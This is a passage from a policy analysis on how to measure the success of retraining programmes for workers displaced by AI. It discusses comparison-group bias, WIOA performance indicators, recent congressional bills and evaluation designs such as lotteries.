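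Most studies that compare exposed with less exposed occupations have found no clear relative fall in employment, which also favours the milder view. But *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) shows that such results exclude little. Adults spent only 4% to 6% of their work hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and neither of the paper's two main re-estimates from the government's household survey could rule out a fall in employment fully proportional to those hours.

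### Comparison workers whose jobs come back

AI could make it harder to find comparison workers whose recovery shows how trainees would have done without the course, because some employers regret their layoffs and others don't. Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, cites a July survey by the recruiter Robert Half in which 32% of US hiring managers whose organisations had cut positions because of AI said they later had to reinstate the same or similar roles. Hong also reports a survey by SHL, a talent assessment firm, in which 19.1% of American respondents said that AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back. The SHL figure can't describe the whole workforce, because it would mean nearly 30 million people, about four times the number the government counted as displaced for any reason over three years. Robert Half's figure is more plausible, but it counts managers and does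 not show how many jobs returned.

People who expect their employer to call them back have little reason to start a long course, so they are likely to be more common among comparison workers than among trainees. In the example with a lasting loss, if 20% of the comparison group return to their old $15,000 jobs and no trainees do, the comparison group earns an average of about $10,650 a quarter after a year, against $10,060 for the trainees. The course really added $500 a quarter, but it appears to have reduced earnings by $590. Even a 9% return rate would hide the benefit completely.

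The rules of US programmes could increase this imbalance, because the main route into the Dislocated Worker stream is for people unlikely to return to their previous industry or occupation. Hyman and colleagues drew their comparison workers from the general employment service, which has no such rule, and did not match on expected recall. Only about 35% of the training periods in their initial sample came through the Dislocated Worker stream alone, which limits the possible error. Any such error would also make their large estimated gain too low.

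A longer earnings history would not solve the problem, because two people's earnings can be the same until an evaluator matches them and differ only afterwards. Two people may each have earned $15,000 for years and earn $5,000 now. One has lost $4,000 for good because AI does her old job. The other was laid off by a struggling firm in a healthy industry and has lost only $1,000 for good, so $9,000 of the $10,000 fall is temporary. With ρ at 0.7, the first person earns $10,060 after a year with the course, and the second earns $11,840 without it.

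Temporary layoffs may already have affected published results. In Jacobs and Canedy's records, the share of positive outcomes peaked at 65% in the 2020 programme year and fell to 48% in 2023. Jacobs and Canedy suggest that post-pandemic demand for workers raised the 2020 figure. Many layoffs in 2020 were temporary, so people returning to their old jobs could also account for part of the peak.

Asking people at registration whether they expect their old employer to call them back would help. Dropping those who later return would remove successful jobseekers from the comparison group and make the course look better than it was.

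### Jobs taken from other jobseekers

The programme can also make comparison workers do worse, because trainees may take jobs that those workers would otherwise have got. An ordinary lottery can't detect this effect.

Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used two lotteries to measure whether helping some jobseekers harms others. The first set the share of eligible jobseekers in each of 235 French labour markets who would be offered intensive job counselling: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The second chose who received the offers. The participants were young and college-educated, and had gone at least six months without stable work. Comparing jobseekers with and without offers in the same market gave the effect that an ordinary trial would find. Comparing those without offers to jobseekers in markets without the programme showed how much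 competition from the-counselled jobseekers had harmed them.

J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports that after eight months people offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work than others in the same town. But those others were 2.1 points less likely to have it than jobseekers in towns without the programme. The true advantage of an offer was therefore only about 0.4 points, and an ordinary trial, which compares people within the same town, would have made it look about six times as large. In the most competitive labour markets, people who weren't offered the programme were 7.7 points less likely to have long-term work than jobseekers in towns without it. After a year, people offered the programme no longer had an advantage over others in their town.

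A Swedish experiment was more encouraging. In *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?*, Cheung, Egebark and colleagues (2019) randomly chose 36 of 72 employment offices to offer extra meetings with caseworkers, then randomly chose which newly unemployed people at those offices would get them. The rate of leaving unemployment rose by 4.6% for people assigned to the meetings and fell by 3.8% for the others at the same offices. The harm to the others was much larger where vacancies were scarce. The researchers found no sign that the offices had cut back their help for these people, so the two groups must have been competing for jobs. Their model still predicted that offering the meetings to everyone would lower the unemployment rate by about 0.2 percentage points, partly because firms would post more vacancies. In the version published in 2025, Cheung and colleagues conclude that whether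 the meetings help overall depends on how many more vacancies firms post.

Both experiments tested job-search help, which gives recipients an advantage over others competing for existing vacancies. Retraining may displace fewer other jobseekers because it can move people into occupations that are short of workers. *Macroeconomic Effects of Active Labour Market Policies* (2022), a study of German programmes, describes another advantage, which is that other jobseekers face less competition while trainees are in class. These advantages would weaken if thousands of office workers in one city lost their jobs to AI and most of them trained for the same few occupations. The French losses were largest where educated jobseekers competed mainly with each other and where the labour market was weak, and a wave of AI layoffs could easily produce both conditions.

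### Retraining into work that AI later does

Even a perfect comparison group can't show what happens after the follow-up ends. Suppose a course costs $6,000 in fees and lost pay and raises earnings by $500 a quarter, so that it pays for itself after three years. If AI takes over the occupation it trains workers for after two years, the course will have returned only $4,000. An evaluation one year after the course would find the same $500 quarterly gain whether or not AI later took over the occupation.

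A wage-recovery measure could make repeated failures look like successes. Suppose the claims processor's temporary shortfall disappears after her first course, and she earns $11,500. AI then replaces her in the new occupation too. She permanently loses another $3,000 a quarter, has a temporary shortfall of $5,000, and takes a second course that again adds $500. The figures are illustrative.

| | Pay before layoff | Pay at entry | Pay one year later | Recorded gain |
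|---|---|---|---|---|
| First course | $15,000 | $5,000 | $10,060 | +$5,060 |
| Second course | $11,500 | $3,500 | $7,800 | +$4,300 |

An office that used entry baselines would record two large gains for a worker who now earns 52% of her original pay. If it used her pay just before the second layoff instead, it would record a 68% recovery. It would see the full decline only by comparing her current pay with what she earned before the first layoff.

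Retrained workers risk another layoff because they often move into jobs that are also exposed to AI. In the records that Hyman and colleagues used, most trainees moved into occupations at least as exposed to AI as the ones they had left. Mei also found that workers displaced from exposed jobs often took other exposed jobs. But exposure alone predicts another layoff poorly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the fall in young workers' employment was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assists workers. A course that leads to an exposed job may therefore be a good choice if AI mainly makes workers in that job more productive.

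Moving into less office-based work does not guarantee protection from automation either. Jacobs and Canedy cite the economist David Deming's estimate that about 40% of participants go into low-wage support roles, such as nursing assistant, and describe these roles as highly vulnerable to automation. That seems too pessimistic for nursing assistants as long as AI mostly handles text and images, since much of their work is physical. It would seem less pessimistic if robots improved quickly. Programme administrators have to choose courses without knowing which of these forecasts is right, and a one-year earnings figure does not show whether they chose well.

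### Observations that would distinguish the cases

The most useful evidence would be the quarterly earnings of displaced workers who did not retrain, tracked for at least three years after the layoff. These earnings would show how much of the fall in earnings was temporary, without any effect of training mixed in.

| Observation | Lasting loss | Pay keeps falling | Quick recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
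| Earnings of displaced workers who did not train | Rise, then level off well below old pay | Rise briefly, then stall or fall | Return close to old pay within a year or two |
| Pay of new hires in the old occupation | Lower than before, but steady | Falls year after year | Little changed |
| Return to the old employer or occupation | Rare | Rare, or at ever lower pay | Common |

Three further records would identify people whom this table doesn't cover:

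- **Notice and job status at entry.** The date of notice, the last day in the old job and the date of enrolment would separate people who came early from those who came at their lowest point.
- **First jobs.** Data on hiring by age can show that firms are taking on fewer young people, but the usual counts of hires and separations don't show who is entering the labour market for the first time. Following each year's graduates would.
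- **Later layoffs.** A record that links a person's successive periods in public programmes would show whether the occupation they trained for had lasted.

To establish that AI was the cause, researchers would also need to know how much each occupation uses AI. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* recommends that employment trackers publish the hours of AI use in each occupation alongside the employment figures. If, among people who lost their jobs in the same months and places, earnings fell most in the occupations where AI use had grown fastest, AI would be a much more likely explanation than a general slowdown in hiring.

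## How current and proposed programmes would count success

The official indicators for WIOA do not compare participants' earnings with any earlier figure, so recovery from a low starting point cannot be counted as a gain. They also have no comparison group, so they don't show what the services added. Earlier US programmes used other measures, with problems that the new schemes for workers displaced by AI could easily repeat.

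### The indicators in current law

Section 116 of WIOA sets six primary indicators for the Adult and Dislocated Worker streams.

| Indicator | Timing |
|---|---|
| Share of participants in unsubsidised work | Second quarter after leaving |
| Share of participants in unsubsidised work | Fourth quarter after leaving |
| Median earnings of those in unsubsidised work | Second quarter after leaving |
| Share of trainees who gain a recognised credential | Up to one year after leaving |
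| Share of trainees who make measurable progress in skills | During the programme year |
| Effectiveness in serving employers, judged by whether people stay with the same employer | Second and fourth quarters after leaving |

The House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *A Stronger Workforce for America Act Bill Summary* credits WIOA with improving accountability through a single set of metrics. A common set makes programmes easier to compare.

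The median-earnings indicator reflects both the programme's effect and everything else that determines pay, above all what participants usually earn, which depends on who enrolled. Median quarterly earnings in the Dislocated Worker stream were $9,897 in the year to June 2025. An average course adds about $250 a quarter, or 2.5% of that median, according to the combined trials. A state could therefore raise its median much more by enrolling better-paid people than by improving its courses.

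WIOA partly allows for mean reversion. The Department of Labor uses a statistical model to adjust each state's targets for local economic conditions and participants' characteristics, including whether they lost high-wage jobs. A state that serves people with poor prospects therefore gets a lower target. But the Department fits the model to other participants' outcomes, so a state that beats its target has done better than similar programmes elsewhere. If none of those programmes raised earnings, about half would still beat their targets.

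### Earlier measures with a baseline

Under WIA, the Department of Labor did use wage-recovery measures, with a different baseline for each stream. For adults, it calculated a change in earnings over six months:

(earnings in the second and third quarters after leaving) − (earnings in the second and third quarters before registration)

For dislocated workers, the earnings replacement rate divided the same later earnings by what they had earned in the second and third quarters before their layoff. Both measures covered only people who had a job in the first quarter after leaving the programme.

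The claims processor from the first section earned $15,000 a quarter, then $6,000, $2,000 and $1,000 before she enrolled. Suppose she earns $10,500 in each follow-up quarter, and would have earned $10,000 without the course.

| Measure | With the course | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| WIA adult earnings change, two quarters | +$13,000 | +$12,000 |
| WIA earnings replacement rate | 70% | 67% |
| WIOA earnings in the second quarter after leaving | $10,500 | $10,000 |

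An official would see only the first column. She would count as a great success on the adult measure and a disappointment on the replacement rate, and she would fall slightly above the national median on the current indicator.

The adult measure was better designed than a simple comparison with the quarter of entry, because it skipped the worst of the dip. The warehouse packer usually earns $8,000 a quarter and takes a useless course when her pay drops to $5,000. If the two follow-up quarters came four and five quarters after entry, the measure would record a gain of about $1,280. A baseline of twice her entry-quarter pay would give a gain of about $4,780. Looking back further therefore removes nearly three-quarters of the error for someone whose pay fell gradually, but much less for someone who lost a good job a year earlier.

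In mid-2006 the Department replaced both measures with average earnings after leaving. It mainly wanted common measures across many federal programmes, but the old ones had also created awkward incentives. GAO reported in 2002 that local staff were reluctant to serve people who seemed unlikely to find work or to earn more than before. Enrolling a laid-off worker with high previous pay could lower the replacement rate even if the course helped a great deal, and someone who already had a steady job was unlikely to show a large increase in earnings. Dropping the comparison with previous earnings removed the incentives to avoid these two groups, but programmes still had an incentive to enrol people who would earn well anyway.

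### Performance scores and programme effects under JTPA

The same problem arose earlier under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), which rewarded local centres financially for their participants' employment and pay soon after leaving. Because the JTPA trial had a control group, James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith could compare these short-run scores with estimates of what the programme had added. In *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002), they found that the scores were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to long-run effects.

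A weak relationship is what one should expect. A score based on later earnings is the sum of what a person would have earned anyway and the programme effect. Suppose the first part varies between people with a standard deviation of $5,000 a quarter and the second with a standard deviation of $500. If the two are unrelated, the correlation between scores and effects is

500 ÷ √(5,000² + 500²) ≈ 0.10

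so differences in effects explain about 1% of the variation in scores. If people with good prospects tend to gain slightly less from training, with a correlation of −0.2 between the two parts, the correlation between scores and effects becomes about −0.10. Averaging over a centre's participants reduces the role of individual luck, but not the differences that come from whom the centre enrols.

The incentive to pick applicants who are likely to score well is called cream-skimming. In this illustration, a centre has one place and three applicants.

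| | Payroll clerk | Software tester | Receptionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly pay before layoff | $9,000 | $16,000 | $8,000 |
| Earnings at entry | $1,000 | $9,000 | $4,000 |
| Later earnings without the course | $8,500 | $11,900 | $5,000 |
| Later earnings with the course | $8,600 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Change from entry | **+$7,600** | +$3,000 | +$2,000 |
| Share of old pay | **96%** | 75% | 75% |
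| Programme effect | $100 | $100 | **$1,000** |

A centre that wanted to report high earnings would choose the tester, and one judged against either baseline would choose the clerk. None of the measures would lead a centre to choose the receptionist, who would gain ten times as much as the others.

Heckman, Heinrich and Smith found that centres did respond to the standards, but that cream-skimming made little difference to the programme's total benefit. This is to be expected if scores barely predict who gains, because selecting people by their likely scores is then close to selecting them at random with respect to gains. Cream-skimming is objectionable mainly because it is unfair to the people with poor prospects who are turned away. This unfairness could become more serious with AI, since many of the exposed workers with the least capacity to adapt are clerks and receptionists, and a programme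 judged by earnings levels would look more successful if it enrolled software developers instead.

### Bills for workers displaced by AI

CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that many of the recent bills in Congress would create training programmes. None of those discussed here has become law.

The *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would give priority to an unusually broad range of people, including those on unemployment benefits, dislocated workers, people whose hours or earnings have materially declined, recent graduates facing weak hiring, and workers in exposed occupations. Nobody would have to show that AI was the main cause of their difficulties. The money would pay for training accounts, courses leading to credentials, partnerships with employers, and pilots that could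 include wage insurance.

Those priorities would bring people with very different earnings histories into one programme. People whose earnings have recently declined are in a dip almost by definition. Graduates may have no earlier earnings. The bill would also fund employers to retrain staff whose jobs they expect AI to change, and most of these staff would still be on full pay when they started training. A single average of the change in earnings since entry would combine large rises from the first two groups with small changes or falls from the third, so it would change whenever the mix of participants changed.

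Warner's bill lets the Secretary of Labor choose the measures, which must cover employment, earnings, credentials, job quality and several other outcomes. The Secretary must also study the "impact" of the activities, using wage records and analysis by outside researchers, and the head of GAO must review the programme within three years. The evaluation clause doesn't specify a baseline or require a comparison group, so officials could satisfy it with figures like those WIOA produces now. Three years is also short, because workers who enrolled a year after enactment would have at most two years of results, and in Ohio the gains from WIA training appeared only after about ten quarters.

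The bill's most useful provision for evaluators may be a modest one that would offer states grants to add job titles, hours and work locations to their wage records. Data on hours would let evaluators distinguish a cut in hourly pay from a shorter working week, and job titles would supply the missing data that limited the occupation-based retrainability index to a small fraction of participants. In Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), the economist Liya Palagashvili also urges Congress to add occupations to wage records.

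Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September 2026, would tax digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reports that the fund would start with $30 billion and pay for small-business programmes and "paid service-to-career pathways" into work that depends on human judgement, trust or physical presence. Unemployment benefits would replace at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks. In *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Kelly's office, Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes help for people ranging from those starting their careers to those displaced mid-career. Roll Call's article mentions no measure of success.

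Participants in paid service would see their earnings jump on the first day, because the programme itself would be paying them. WIOA's indicators exclude these earnings by counting only unsubsidised work, and a new programme should do the same.

Senator Ron Wyden's draft would create "transition wages" for people retraining after AI displaces them. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes the aim as helping them move into higher-paying jobs, but gives no test of whether they do. Accounts differ on how long the support would last. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) gives up to 26 extra weeks, but also cites a report of income support for up to two years and a pilot that would help with tuition.

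The length of a course affects its measured success as well as its cost. If a worker has a temporary earnings shortfall of $3,000 a quarter that fades at the slow rate implied by studies of mass layoffs, about 8% a quarter, then about $850 of it would have faded two quarters after a six-month course, and about $1,700 two quarters after a two-year course. Measured from entry, the longer course would appear to produce twice the gain even if neither course had any effect.

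The draft's rules for ordinary unemployment benefits suggest a possible solution. Under the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, the weekly benefit is 75% of a worker's earnings in the highest-paid quarter of a recent year, divided by 13, up to a state maximum. For the claims processor, that is about $865 a week before any maximum. If she claims promptly, the state must look up what she earned before her layoff to calculate the benefit. The benefit system would already hold a pre-layoff baseline for most displaced workers, along with the date they lost their jobs.

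GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* reviews six further bills introduced in the year to March 2026. They mainly aim to improve data or support training, including through pilots and evaluations.

| Bill | Main content |
|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Employers' reports on layoffs and other job changes linked to AI |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | New survey questions, tracking of job moves, disclosure of AI's role in mass layoffs |
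| Workforce of the Future Act of 2025 | Technology education, and training for workers in the industries AI affects most |
| AI Workforce Training Act | Tax relief for employers that train staff to use AI |
| Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act of 2026 | Shares its title with earlier bills to train workers at risk from automation |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026 | A commission to recommend legislation |

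Congress.wiki's *Workforce of the Future Act of 2025* lists programme evaluation among the bill's requirements. The PREPARE Act would spend $7 million over five years on benchmarks of which tasks AI can automate, in order to improve forecasts of retraining needs, according to Nextgov's *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025). Such forecasts could help administrators choose courses, but they wouldn't show whether the courses worked. Liberty Nation's *New Bill Targets AI in the American Workplace* describes tax relief of 30% of approved expenses, up to $2,500 per worker a year. Most of the people trained under it would have jobs and no recent fall in pay, so any rise in their pay could be the raise they would have had anyway.

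GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers likely to lose their jobs, so Warner's approach of not asking for proof seems sensible.

Congress can require much stronger evidence. *Workforce Opportunities for Communities in Recovery Act*, by Skeete, summarises a proposal to amend WIOA to create a pilot for areas hit by addiction, with an independent evaluation that uses randomised designs. The pilot would cost $25 million to $37.5 million a year, far less than a $30 billion fund.

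### The RAISE US pilots

Privately funded programmes may produce results sooner. RAISE US, a nonprofit led by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, has more than $500 million for new forms of education and training, according to ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). It is starting with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah and plans to pilot programmes that help people change careers. It hopes to offer workers a chance at new, higher-paying jobs instead of layoffs. The article does not give eligibility rules or a measure of success.

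Measuring success by higher pay requires a baseline. Pay while unemployed is too easy to beat, and even a good programme could leave workers earning less than they did in their old jobs.

The group is well placed to do better than either. Its advisers include the economists Raj Chetty, David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson. At the $13,000 per offer found in the review of retraining trials, $500 million would pay for about 38,000 places. A trial large enough to detect an effect of $250 a quarter would need about 6,300 places, which would take a sixth of the money and still help people. It would be wise to use an outside evaluator, because the partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, which have an interest in showing that displaced workers can recover.

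### Lotteries when places run out

The simplest design is a lottery for places in a programme that already has more eligible applicants than it can serve. If 1,000 people apply for 500 places, the programme picks 500 at random and tracks the earnings of all 1,000 through existing wage records, which is cheap compared with surveys. Because selection is random, those chosen and those turned away would, on average, recover equally from their setbacks without the training. Most of the extra cost goes on recruiting enough applicants, explaining the lottery and keeping the two groups separate.

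Because 500 people will go without in any case, a draw does not deny help to any more people, and it is arguably fairer than a queue that favours those who heard early. The objection that it is wrong to refuse help to someone who has just lost a job does hold if the programme leaves places empty to create a control group. It also has more force if some applicants are in much greater need, but the programme can guarantee places to the neediest, or give them better odds and allow for those odds in the analysis.

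If everyone who qualifies has a right to help, as may be the case with transition wages, an evaluator can't allocate it by lottery. The evaluator can instead randomly choose who gets an extra phone call or an appointment to explain the offer. This denies nobody help, but it needs far more people than a lottery would, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in take-up between those who get the extra contact and those who don't.

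| Difference in take-up between the groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 100 percentage points | 6,300 |
| 50 points | 25,200 |
| 10 points | 630,000 |

A phone call that persuades one person in ten to train would be nearly useless for measuring the effect of a typical course, because the study would need about 1.26 million people across its two groups.

### Staggered starts

A programme that can't open everywhere at once can draw lots to decide the order. This is easier to defend than refusing some people permanently, because everyone eventually gets the service. But a year's delay can harm someone whose savings are running out. Random order is justified only while staff and course places are limited, and those waiting should still get job-search help. Comparing them with people already in training then shows what training adds to that help.

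The main scientific drawback of staggering entry is that the comparison group disappears once its members start training. In the records that Andersson and colleagues studied, trainees in the Adult stream took about a year and a half to out-earn similar people who did not train. A one-year stagger would end before that point, so the comparison would mostly capture the earnings people gave up while in class. People who know their turn is coming may also stop looking for work, which would make early training look better than it was.

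Drawing lots among offices instead of individuals can also reveal harm to other jobseekers, as the French and Swedish experiments did. It requires a larger sample, because people at the same office share a labour market. If each office has 200 participants and 1% of the variation in earnings lies between offices, the sample must grow by a factor of

1 + (200 − 1) × 0.01 ≈ 3

That means about 19,000 people in each group, at roughly 190 offices in all.

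### Comparison workers from the same layoff

Where random assignment isn't possible, the best comparison workers are probably former colleagues. Suppose an insurer closes a claims department of 400 people and 100 retrain. The other 300 lost the same kind of job on the same day, and any fall in the value of claims experience affects them too. An evaluator should compare each trainee with colleagues who were still out of work on the day that trainee enrolled, and keep those colleagues in the comparison group even if they enrol later. Dropping them would leave the group with too many people who found jobs quickly. The estimate then measures the effect of training now rather than training later or never.

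The layoff notices that large employers must already file would identify many of these groups. The PREPARE Act would also require the notices to disclose whether AI was a factor. Employers may exaggerate AI's role, but this would do little to distort the comparisons, because each one is made within a single employer.

This design costs the least because the earnings are already in state records, though linking them takes time and legal agreements. The ethical objection is about privacy, because people who never joined a programme have not agreed to take part in a study of it. Removing names before analysis and publishing only group results addresses much of this concern, and nobody loses access to help. The usual weakness of matching remains, since the 100 who retrained may have been more determined than the 300, or may have had worse job offers.

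### Results over several years

Whatever its design, a programme can publish participants' earnings relative to both baselines, before the layoff and at entry, alongside the same figures for the comparison group. Measurement should start at entry so that it includes time in class, and people without work should be counted as earning zero. In this illustration, both groups earned $15,000 a quarter before the layoff and $3,000 a quarter at entry.

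| Year after entry | Trainees' quarterly earnings | Comparison group's | Difference | Running total of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | $6,500 | −$2,500 | −$10,000 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $9,700 | +$300 | −$8,800 |
| 3 | $10,500 | $10,000 | +$500 | −$6,800 |
| 4 | $10,600 | $10,000 | +$600 | −$4,400 |

By the fourth year, trainees earn 71% of their old pay, $7,600 a quarter more than at entry. The comparison group earns 67% of its old pay, $7,000 a quarter more than at entry. The gains since entry show that most of the trainees' rise would have happened without retraining, and the comparison with old pay shows how much of the loss remains for both groups.

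Following people for longer costs little once the records are linked. A stronger objection is that officials might keep paying for useless courses while they wait. They can publish results every year and close courses that leave people further behind with no sign of catching up, but they should be slow to judge a course by trainees' early losses. In the example, if the $600 advantage lasted, trainees would make up their lost earnings nearly six years after enrolling. Warner's bill calls for a recommendation on the fund's future four to five years after enactment, when even people who enrolled in the first months would still be behind.
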